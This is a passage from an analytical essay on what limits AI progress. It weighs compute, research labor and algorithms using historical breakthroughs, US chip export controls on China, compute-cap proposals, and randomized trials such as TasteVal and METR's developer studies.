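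In this example, annual measurement overstates the gain by a third. If the company instead measures every quarter, and compute and new algorithms both improve evenly through the year, the error falls to about 2% a quarter, or 7% over the year. This is because compute grows only 1.3-fold between measurements, and each quarter's algorithms contain a quarter of the year's scale dependence. Later gains from algorithms the company already had correctly count as gains from compute.

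Davidson's arithmetic is right, but he is guessing about how companies measure, and he calls for them to publish the data that would settle it. Frequent measurement also corrects only for gains that grow after a discovery. It doesn't show whether the company would have made the discovery without more compute. A new design that beats the old one by 20% at 10^25 operations may have looked useless at 10^24, and a company stuck at 10^24 might have abandoned it. To test this, the company could run its newest algorithms at the compute levels of several years ago and count how many still help.

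The essays published by Epoch AI put more weight on this second problem. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) describes the Sanderson study, which he co-wrote, and argues that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. His example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. In 2019 its inventors tested it mainly on small models, where memory was rarely a problem, so its value became clear only later. He suggests that compute-dependent improvements account for perhaps 99% of historical gains.

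A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* objected that the three largest advances Josephson names all began at tiny scale. The objection is strong for the transformer. The larger of the original transformers used about 2.3 × 10^19 operations, which one H100 chip could do in roughly 15 to 30 hours at the speed of the DataComp-LM runs. Its inventors found it with little compute, though its gains needed much more to become enormous. Josephson's better argument is that experiments now considered small beside a frontier run, on dozens or hundreds of H100s, are far larger than anything an academic group could run a few years ago.

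In his essay, Ho considers two corrections to earlier estimates of the return to research. Those estimates assumed that efficiency grew about 3x a year. At his guess of 10x, the growth rate and the estimated return roughly double (ln 10 / ln 3 is 2.1). But the estimates also attribute all algorithmic progress to research effort and experiments, when some of it may have come from larger training runs, which would lower the return. He concludes that a self-sustaining acceleration is less likely than he had thought, though still possible. As evidence against putting too much weight on scale, he notes that capabilities improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

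Forethought argues that scale dependence could make an acceleration more likely. If each level of compute opens up a new set of useful algorithms, future progress may be faster or slower than past progress, and AI researchers who start from much larger runs may find many improvements that nobody could see before. This is possible, but Forethought doesn't quantify the effect, and if compute stayed fixed, the set of algorithms to explore would be fixed too.

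Most of this evidence is about pretraining loss, so it may not apply to reinforcement learning. Forethought expects scale to matter there too, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce its successes. But nobody has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute as cleanly as Gundlach's team did for the transformer.

Regulators who limit the size of training runs need to know how quickly better algorithms would erode the limit. One proposal for an international agreement would cap runs at 10^24 operations and assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capped run would become ten times as effective in about two years. Forethought calculates from the first version of Gundlach's paper that efficiency at a fixed 10^18 operations doubled only about every 13 months between 2017 and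 2025. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take about three and a half years. Nearly all of that progress came from the transformer, so the limit would last much longer without another discovery of that size. However, a cap of 10^24 is a million times higher than 10^18, so developers could still use many scale-dependent improvements that helped little in Gundlach's runs.

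## Learning from past breakthroughs and from shortages

Few people can pay for the training runs that ablations need, but anyone can study past breakthroughs and shortages. The date of a breakthrough may show which input researchers had been waiting for, and a shortage may show how much progress an industry loses when one input becomes scarce. In both cases many things changed at once, so other explanations are hard to rule out.

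### When each ingredient arrived

In *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Edge, 2016), the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross looked back at six famous AI results from 1994 to 2015. On average, the main algorithm behind each result had been published about 18 years earlier, while its main dataset had been available for less than 3 years. He suggested that datasets had been the limiting factor and that building better ones might bring breakthroughs ten times sooner.

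His list leaves out compute. The table takes four of his cases and adds a rough date for when suitable hardware existed, with the lag before each breakthrough in brackets.

| Breakthrough | Algorithm | Dataset | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue beats the world chess champion, 1997 | NegaScout search, 1983 (14 years) | 700,000 grandmaster games, 1991 (6 years) | IBM's final chess chips, 1997 (0 years) |
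| Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 1991 (20 years) | Wikipedia and other texts, updated 2010 (1 year) | IBM's Power7 servers, 2010 (1 year) |
| GoogLeNet recognizes objects almost as well as people, 2014 | Convolutional networks, 1989 (25 years) | ImageNet, 2010 (4 years) | Google's system for training on many machines, 2012 (2 years) |
| DeepMind's system matches people at 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, 1992 (23 years) | A collection of over 50 games, 2013 (2 years) | Fast graphics chips, about 2010 (5 years) |
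| Average lag | 20.5 years | 3.3 years | 2 years |

By Wissner-Gross's reasoning, compute now looks like the limiting factor. The difference between 2 years and 3.3 is not meaningful with four cases and such rough dates, but the comparison shows that his conclusion depended on which ingredients he compared.

The long lag for algorithms depends on how he dated them. He dated each algorithm from the first publication of its ancestor, but each dataset from its latest version. Watson's texts had been updated a year before the breakthrough, but Wikipedia had existed since 2001. GoogLeNet relied on dropout, a training method from 2012, and DeepMind introduced the variant of Q-learning used in its Atari system in 2013. If we date GoogLeNet and the Atari system from these newer methods, the average algorithm in his six cases is 11 years old instead of 18. If we date Watson's data from 2001, the average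 dataset is 4 years old instead of 3. With both changes, the datasets are still newer, but the average algorithm is less than three times as old as the average dataset, instead of almost seven times.

The list also contains only successes and leaves out datasets that led to nothing for a decade, so it can't show how often a new dataset brings a breakthrough. Estimating that would require listing every large dataset released in some period, counting how many led to a breakthrough within three years, and doing the same for new algorithms and new hardware. Cause may also run the other way, with better algorithms prompting new datasets. Researchers built the Atari collection to test learning algorithms, and people tend to build such collections once the algorithms are promising enough to need them.

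Even if every date is exact, comparing the lags between each ingredient and the breakthrough will make the last ingredient to arrive look decisive. Suppose a breakthrough needs an algorithm from 1990, hardware from 2008 and a dataset from 2010, and takes two years of work once all three exist. The lags are 22, 4 and 2 years, which points to the dataset as the constraint. That is correct for 2009, but in 2000 the hardware was missing too, so the dataset alone would not have been enough. If the dataset had come out in 1995 and the hardware in 2010, the same method would have pointed to compute. The lags therefore show the order in which the ingredients arrived, but are weak evidence of which one will be scarce next.

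Wissner-Gross also predicted that the algorithms and hardware of 2016 might already be enough for machines to write long creative works at a human level, complete standardized exams or even pass the Turing test within a few years, if someone supplied the right data. Models have since passed many such exams, but they used better data, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and training runs thousands of times larger than those of 2016. Nobody has done this with the methods of 2016, though nobody can prove that those methods would have failed with ideal data.

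### AlexNet without one of its ingredients

People often test a historical cause by asking whether the event would have happened without it. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, shows why this test can't pick out a bottleneck. It failed to include the right label among its five guesses for 15.3% of images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, who built it, reported enough detail to run the test on each input:

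- Without the data, it would have failed. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million labeled images. Most earlier collections had tens of thousands, which a network of that size could simply have memorized.
- Without the compute, it would have failed. Training took five to six days on two graphics chips made for video games. If ordinary processors were 20 times slower, a single run would have taken almost four months, and the researchers needed many runs.
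- Without the newer algorithms, it would probably have failed. A simpler activation function let a similar network learn six times faster in a trial on a smaller set of images. Even with 1.2 million images, the network overfitted badly until the researchers added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of it during training.

Asking whether a breakthrough would have happened with one input completely removed doesn't identify the binding constraint, which is the input for which a small increase would help most. If the breakthrough needed all three inputs, each gets full credit, and the credits add up to 300%.

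Two smaller experiments in the same paper come closer to answering that question. A reduced network that fit on one chip had an error rate 1.2 percentage points higher than the two-chip version. First training a slightly larger network on all 15 million images then in ImageNet, about 12 times as many, lowered the error of a single network from 18.2% to 16.6%. Per doubling, compute helped more than data in 2012, since twice the chips cut the error by 1.2 points and 12 times the images cut it by 1.6. The comparison is rough, because the extra images also took more compute and many of them showed things outside the competition's categories. But it ranks the two inputs, which the "without it" test can't do.

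In the two years after AlexNet, the competition kept using the same 1.2 million images, but by 2014 GoogLeNet had cut the error to 6.7%. That improvement came from algorithms and compute, although Wissner-Gross credits GoogLeNet's success to a four-year-old dataset.

### Cutting China off from chips

A shortage imposed from outside is better evidence than the date of a breakthrough, because it deliberately changes one input at a known time. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale of the best AI chips to China. It tightened the rules a year later and announced further restrictions in November 2026. These restrictions are close to a natural experiment, although the government chose its target because Chinese AI was advancing.

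The controls have kept China's computing power well below America's. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. It estimates the site's electrical power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then uses Huawei's sales to work out which chips the site probably holds. Horinger's estimated computing capacity is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% (3% to 12% across the interval) of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Only two of the other Chinese sites it reviews are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

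A comparison of two sites is a better guide to the largest possible training run than to a country's total computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in national totals at nine to one, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at roughly seven to one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found about 75% of the computing power of AI supercomputers in the United States and 15% in China, or five to one. These counts use different methods, so the gap may not have widened, but there is no sign that it has closed. Domestic chips won't close it soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. Memory is also scarce, and Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth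 memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

If compute is what holds Chinese companies back, how far behind they should be depends on how they get better algorithms. Suppose the leaders have nine times as much compute and everyone's compute grows 4.5-fold a year. If better algorithms come from experiments, which also take compute, then a Chinese company today is where the leaders were when they had a ninth of their present compute. That was ln 9 / ln 4.5 years ago, or about 18 months. If the company can instead use the leaders' algorithms as soon as they exist, it is behind only in training compute. The leaders' effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, grows 13.5-fold a year, so the lag is ln 9 / ln 13.5 years, or about 10 months.

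The best Chinese models seem to be much closer than that. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models that anyone can download with the best ones that companies sell access to. On December 3, 2026, the top downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, compared with 130 days when DeepSeek-R1 was released in January 2025. The lag at release therefore halved in two years, while the compute gap did not shrink.

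Other measures give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts downloadable models about four months behind, both on Epoch AI's index and on METR's measurements of task length. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Wang estimates that Chinese companies are six to nine months behind. The table converts each lag into a gap in effective compute, assuming the frontier's effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year.

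| Estimate | Lag | Implied gap in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | 3 months | 1.9x |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | 4 months | 2.4x |
| Barry, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | 3.7–4.6x |
| Wang, November 2026 | 6–9 months | 3.7–7.0x |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8–10 months | 5.7–8.7x |

On private benchmarks, the implied gap is close to the national gap in chips, as we would expect if compute is the constraint and algorithms spread freely. On Raschka's index, something other than Chinese compute has compensated for a factor of about four. Faster growth could explain part of that factor. If progress at the frontier was twice as fast in 2026, a three-month lag would correspond to a gap of 3.7x instead of 1.9x, so the compute gap can widen even when the lag in months stays constant.

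Raschka's figures also allow a rough comparison with a company that has plenty of chips. The best American downloadable model, Ergo, comes from Amazon, which owns a huge number of AI chips and faces no export controls. Ergo was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi. Amazon may have tried less hard or kept better models to itself, but its lag shows that a model can be several months behind without a chip shortage.

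Chinese developers mostly blame their lag on compute. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that China trails the US by six to 18 months because of limited computing power, not a lack of talent, as Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*. A transcript of the meeting leaked in July, and 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, confirmed it with one of the investors. According to 凤凰网's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang said that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips and was 12 to 18 months behind the Americans with a twentieth of their compute. If algorithms spread freely, a 20-fold compute gap implies a lag of 14 months, which is within that range.

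He had a reason to stress compute, since he was raising money and money buys chips. But he also said that research on chains of thought, the written reasoning that models produce before they answer, takes few chips and mainly needs ideas. That kind of research produced DeepSeek-R1, the model that made many people doubt the controls. So compute may limit DeepSeek's large training runs while ideas limit some of its research.

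Delays are more direct evidence of a constraint than opinions are. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that using Huawei's chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reported that Liang still told investors that training on domestic chips was a major priority, and that he expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026. DeepSeek probably wouldn't choose worse chips if it could buy as many good ones as it wanted.

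### Other explanations for the short lag

The controls might bind even though the lag is short, because several other things help a follower catch up.

**Distillation**, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, is the most disputed of these methods. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industry. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and trained a model from China's Alibaba on the resulting 10,750 examples. Distillation is attractive because a team pays for a difficult answer once and can reuse it many times. In effect, some of the compute behind the Chinese model came from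 American data centers, so counts of China's chips don't include it.

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Among independent observers, Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, thinks distillation contributed relatively little to Kimi K3, if anything, and Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, calls the model "somewhat distilled".

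Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 appeared, and a new training run takes about three months. Moonshot had therefore probably started training before it could use Fable 5.1, and could have trained on that model's answers only in the last phases. It could still have learned from older American models throughout. Mowshowitz's impression that Kimi K3 was further behind in pretraining than in the later phases fits a company that lacks chips and trains on other models' answers, but it would also fit one that is good at the later phases.

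Stockpiles delayed the effect of the US export controls on chips. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the first ban, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 rules. China's good models of 2023 and 2024 are therefore weak evidence that it could do without American chips. But a stockpile soon becomes too small when needs grow 4.5-fold a year. A company with five times the chips it needs will have just enough after 13 months and less than a quarter of what it needs a year later. Chips from before 2023 therefore can't explain much of the short lag in December 2026.

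Chinese companies can legally use Nvidia chips in data centers abroad, and this rented capacity matters more now. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts it at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. One million is 12 times the estimate for Horinger, so counting only China's own data centers misses much of its compute. The controls therefore tested a milder shortage than they seem to have imposed.

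Published methods let a follower use the results of experiments it didn't have to run. OpenAI put about a tenth of its 2024 research and development compute into final training runs, so a follower that copied everything could match such a run with a tenth of the total compute. Real followers don't copy nearly that much, but MiniMax's share for final runs was 22.6%, which would still reduce a ninefold gap in total compute to a fourfold gap in final runs. Chinese companies also make their own discoveries. Moonshot published a change to how a network's layers share information that matched the standard design with 20% less training compute, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. That is a gain of 1.25x, or about one month of progress at the frontier.

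Benchmarks can make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, because followers know which tests people will use to judge them and can train for them. This would explain why downloadable models trailed by about four months more on private benchmarks than on public ones. DeepSeek-R1 caught up with OpenAI's o1-preview after 130 days on Raschka's index, but *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that no downloadable model had matched the o1 generation after 11 months on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Mowshowitz adds that Kimi K3's scores came from its maximum effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than its rivals use on similar tests. Raschka notes that American companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one.

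Four extra months of lag are equivalent to about 2.4x in effective compute, and MiniMax's allocation to final runs adds another 2.3x. Together these could easily account for the missing factor of four, even without any rented chips or distillation. So the short lag doesn't show that compute is unimportant, and a longer lag wouldn't have shown that it was the only constraint. The controls show that a cut in chip exports slows a follower by months instead of years while the leaders keep publishing, renting out chips and selling access to their models.

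The restrictions of November 2026 are hard to use as a test because several came at once. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes how Washington and the American AI companies moved that month against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be unclear whether the cause was losing chips or losing the American models' answers to train on. One way to separate the two would be to compare Chinese companies that had relied on rented chips with companies that had their own, since both lost access to American models. Loosening the chip controls would also test whether compute is the constraint. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. If compute is the constraint, the lag should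 shrink within about a year of such a sale.

### Forecasts that make compute the driver

Some forecasts assume the answer that the controls leave open. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* predicts how the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow if companies added compute more slowly. In the model, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve through experiments:

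Y = F(A × T)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much additional experiment compute helps. The second equation doesn't include researchers. Algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. If experiment compute and training compute grow at the same rate, the growth rates of both sources of effective compute, and of the time horizon, are proportional to it. Halving compute growth therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Adding human researchers whose number keeps growing 1.6-fold a year reduces the loss from 50% to about 45%.

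OpenAI's spending plans imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. Under the model, AI would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than a simple extension of the trend implies.

Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 allow a partial test of the forecast. Each comes in several sizes that share nearly the same algorithms, so differences within each family mostly reflect training compute. Over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, the logarithm of the time horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation within families. Doubling training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 37%. The largest models fell slightly below the line, and if that continues, a slowdown in compute would cause much longer delays.

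This supports the first equation but doesn't test the second, which half of the forecast depends on. The evidence for the second is that compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2018 to 2025. But the number of researchers also grew steadily, and the data would fit equally well if algorithms improved at a constant rate regardless of compute. Trend decompositions have the same weakness. If algorithms did improve that way, with training compute growing 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.5-fold, halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by only 27%.

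We can therefore tell the theories apart when compute growth slows. METR found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If compute growth halves and stays low, the doubling time should become 14 months under the main model, about 13 if staff keep growing, and less than 10 if algorithms don't depend on compute. The comparison has to wait until algorithms have adjusted, which takes some months in the model. It also fails if AI systems begin to speed up their own development, because the model assumes that labor, whether human or AI, never limits algorithmic progress.

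Larsen and Dean (2026) make a similar assumption in their policy proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They suggest that AI companies disclose how they use their chips, let an auditor check this, and then limit the share used to make AI more capable. The limit would cover training, experiments, data generation and the AI agents that help with them. Chips above the limit would serve customers or run safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by a year.

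A simple calculation gives about the same answer. In their example disclosure, a company uses 64% of its compute on capabilities, so capping that share at 15% cuts it 4.3-fold. If the company's total compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, its compute for capabilities returns to the old level after ln 4.3 / ln 4.5 years, or about 12 months, and stays about a year behind where it would have been without the cap.

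This assumes that progress depends only on compute. A company that had to cut three quarters of its experiments would drop the least promising ones first, and its researchers would keep thinking. Under the equal-weight Cobb-Douglas function from earlier, the cut would slow algorithmic progress 2.1-fold if people do the research and up to 4.3-fold if AI systems on the same chips do it. A year under the cap would then delay algorithmic progress by six to nine months, plus any loss from smaller training runs. The delay would also be shorter if companies found ways to learn from work that counts as serving customers.

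The audited disclosures would provide data to test the estimate. If one company cut its capabilities share fourfold and its algorithmic progress barely slowed, the estimate would be wrong. A slowdown of threefold or more would support it. Chinese companies already work with far fewer chips, but they are a poor substitute for this test because they can learn from leaders that face no limit. If every leading company accepted the cap, none would have anyone ahead to copy.

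## Randomized and controlled experiments on research itself

An AI company could look for its own bottleneck by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute, keeping everything else the same, and comparing their progress. Randomization matters because managers normally give more chips to the teams they expect to do best. Without it, comparing teams with more and fewer chips would attribute some progress to the chips when it came from the teams' talent.

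Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that we would now learn more from a randomized experiment than from further statistical analysis of old data. One reason is that ideas cross between fields. Language models rely on residual connections, which owe much to work on computer vision, so a count of language researchers misses some of the effort behind these models. In a randomized experiment, outside ideas reach every team alike and don't distort the comparison.

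No company has published an experiment of this kind.

### Four groups of teams

The simplest version has four groups. One works as usual, one gets more researchers, one gets more compute, and one gets more of both. After some months, the company measures how far each team's changes cut the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Suppose that it multiplies the inputs by four and gets these results, relative to the usual teams:

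| | Usual compute | Four times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Usual labor | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Four times the labor | 1.8 | 4.0 |

The top right cell gives the elasticity to compute, which is ln 1.8 / ln 4, or 0.42. The bottom left cell gives the same elasticity for labor, so neither input binds more than the other. The bottom right cell lets us estimate σ with the same comparison as in the manager survey, but from measured results. The group given more of both inputs reaches 4.0, which is more than 1.8 × 1.8, so the inputs are complements. A CES function with equal weights fits these numbers when σ is 0.7. If σ were 1, increasing either input alone would have given 2.0.

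The weakness of this comparison is that σ depends on a small gap between large numbers. The next table shows how many teams a company would need for an 80% chance of telling σ = 0.7 from σ = 1, if progress typically varies by a factor of about 1.6 between teams with equal resources.

| Increase in inputs | One input alone, σ = 0.7 | One input alone, σ = 1 | Both inputs | Teams needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
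| 2x | 1.38x | 1.41x | 2x | 12,000 |
| 4x | 1.81x | 2.00x | 4x | 760 |
| 10x | 2.41x | 3.16x | 10x | 110 |

Other questions need far fewer teams. About 70 teams would show whether doubling compute speeds up research at all. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gives two estimates of how much ten times the labor would speed up research, 4.6-fold and not at all, and an experiment with about ten teams could distinguish them.

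To learn why those two estimates differ, the company could also vary the size of the model each team has to improve. One group of teams would get ten times the compute and a target model ten times as large. If total compute matters, this group should make more progress than the usual teams. If only experiments near the size of the target matter, it should do no better, because it can run no more of them than the usual teams can.

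### Why nobody has run it

The tenfold version needs many researchers even with tiny teams. If the usual team has two people and the enlarged one has twenty, 110 teams need about 1,200 researchers. OpenAI has about 4,000 employees, including those who do no research. The company would also have to keep half of its teams at their usual compute while giving the others ten times as much.

The experiment is slow because teams need time to adjust. A result after one month would mostly reflect old habits. σ probably rises as researchers learn to use a new mix of inputs. Some of the most valuable changes also help only in large runs, so a team's progress may not show up until the company trains a big model. Ho and Whitfill point out that testing an idea at the scale of the largest models takes enough compute for a frontier training run, and that few organizations have that much.

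Sharing findings between teams can also distort the experiment. If teams with more chips tell the others what they found, everyone progresses faster and the chips look less useful than they are. The effect of export controls is harder to measure for the same reason, since Chinese companies learn from American leaders. A company could forbid its teams to talk to one another, but that would slow its research.

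Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version in which AI agents supply the labor. A company can start the same agent many times from the same state, give each copy a different budget, and repeat the test until chance variation averages out. The result would describe AI labor, which may replace chips more or less easily than human labor does. For forecasting automated research, this is more useful than a result about human labor.

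*RSIGym* (2026) provides some of the equipment for these experiments. It is a testbed in which an AI agent does research under a fixed budget. The agent spends the budget on generating data, training candidate models and evaluating them, and it can see how much each step uses. An experimenter can measure the effect of more resources by changing only the budget. Estimating σ would also require varying the amount of AI labor separately.

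### Changing who chooses the experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the closest thing so far to a controlled test of research labor. It splits research taste into choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and measures the last two. A "Researcher", either a person or an AI model, describes experiments in words. A "Coder", always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code and reports the results. Because the Researcher can't write experiment code and the Coder can't suggest what to try next, differences in results should come from the Researcher's judgment.

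The benchmark has eight tasks, which cover work such as choosing text to train on, fine-tuning models and making them resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these tasks secret but published another that they didn't use. In it, the Researcher picks 500 million tokens from 5 billion of raw web text in nine languages to train a small model. Each attempt may use one H100 chip for 40 hours.

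The researchers recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid them to review the relevant research before attempting the tasks. At least two experts attempted each task without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt became the baseline. Each AI model made six attempts per task.

Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much compute each Researcher needed to reach the same score. If the expert reaches that score after 40 hours and the model after 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03.

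This is direct evidence that better judgment can save compute. The chip, the Coder and the task stayed the same, and choosing better experiments had the same effect as 2.3 times as many chip-hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also cut off the runs early, and Opus 5.5's multiplier was between 2.0 and 2.4 at every cutoff from 10 to 40 hours. Cutting runs off early is a weaker test than assigning smaller budgets, because every Researcher had planned for 40 hours.

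It does not give σ, because nobody has a scale for how much more labor Opus 5.5 supplies than an expert. A smaller test in the same paper comes closer. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments instead of waiting for results. Total cost rose by 53%, and the model became 1.38 times as efficient with compute. Chip time didn't change, so labor must have risen by more than 53%. Those figures imply labor's elasticity is at most about three quarters of compute's (ln 1.38 / ln 1.53 = 0.76), which would make compute the binding constraint on these tasks. But the interval for the efficiency gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so labor's elasticity could easily be the larger of the two.

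AI Researchers also make the full design affordable. An Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123. If everything except chip time counts as labor and attempts vary as much as the teams above, the tenfold experiment would cost roughly $170,000 with AI Researchers and $5.4 million with experts.

### How far TasteVal's result carries

Forty hours on one H100 is about a ninetieth of the compute that the DataComp-LM researchers used to train one 7-billion-parameter model. Experiments at AI companies are much larger and run side by side. TasteVal's multiplier of 2.3 means reaching a score in less than half the time on a single chip. A company can't assume that the same judgment would let it use less than half as many chips.

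The tasks also have quick, clean scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts still had clean scores, so 0.54 understates how the model would compare with experts in the same conditions.

Frontier models have improved faster at saving compute than at producing better final results. Among the frontier models of each period, the compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of the final result has doubled about every 15 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Opus 5.5's final scores were only 14% higher than the experts', measured from a naive baseline.

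Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model check 540 of the AI Researchers' final submissions for new ideas. It found no components that were missing from the published literature, and the experts' submissions contained none either. The tasks reward careful combination of known methods, so they can't show whether AI is worse than people at inventing new ones.

TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problems to work on, which is harder to score. For a separate benchmark, TASTE, Anthropic had safety researchers compare 92 pairs of research proposals. TASTE scores AI models by how often they agree with the researchers' choices, though human researchers agree with those choices only an estimated 77% of the time. TASTE also can't show whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research.

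### Trials of working developers

METR ran randomized trials on the narrower question of how much AI tools speed up programmers. Experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they planned to do. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one, and the developers recorded how long each task took.

In the first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. On average, they thought AI had saved them around a fifth of their time, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

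METR (2026) then described a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part before now took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI had no effect.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

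Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours by hand, and AI shortens eight of them to 9 hours and two to 1 hour. AI then cuts the total from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer withholds from the trial the two tasks where AI helps most, the trial measures a saving of 10%.

Other problems were smaller. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some developers ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken. Some left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI.

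METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, fixed tasks, and randomizing developers instead of tasks. Randomizing developers would stop them from withholding particular tasks, but people who dislike working without AI would be even less likely to join. An experiment that adds AI labor or chips to what teams already have should have less trouble recruiting, since few teams would turn down extra resources.

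### From faster tasks to faster research

Speeding up programming tasks speeds up research much less. If the 18% saving is accurate and programming is half of a researcher's work, the whole job takes 9% less time, and research labor becomes 1.10 times as productive. Under an equal-weight Cobb-Douglas function with the same chips, algorithmic progress becomes √1.10, or about 1.05, times as fast. If algorithms supply 42% of overall progress, overall progress speeds up by about 2%.

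The trials could also understate AI's effect on research. They measure time on tasks that developers would have done anyway, and leave out projects that are worth trying only because AI reduces the work involved. The participants maintained open-source software, and few of them did the kind of work that researchers at AI companies do.

Speed can mislead in the other direction when people fill the saved time with less useful work. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an elaborate dashboard for her data in an hour. This is a large speed-up on a task she would otherwise have skipped, but the dashboard may do little for her project.

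Errors in self-reports cause errors in forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by about 9%, well below their 15% threshold for self-sustaining progress. They calculated this by spreading a fourfold speed-up, reported by Anthropic staff, over 16 points of the index. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true speed-up was twofold, the gain per point would be about 4%.

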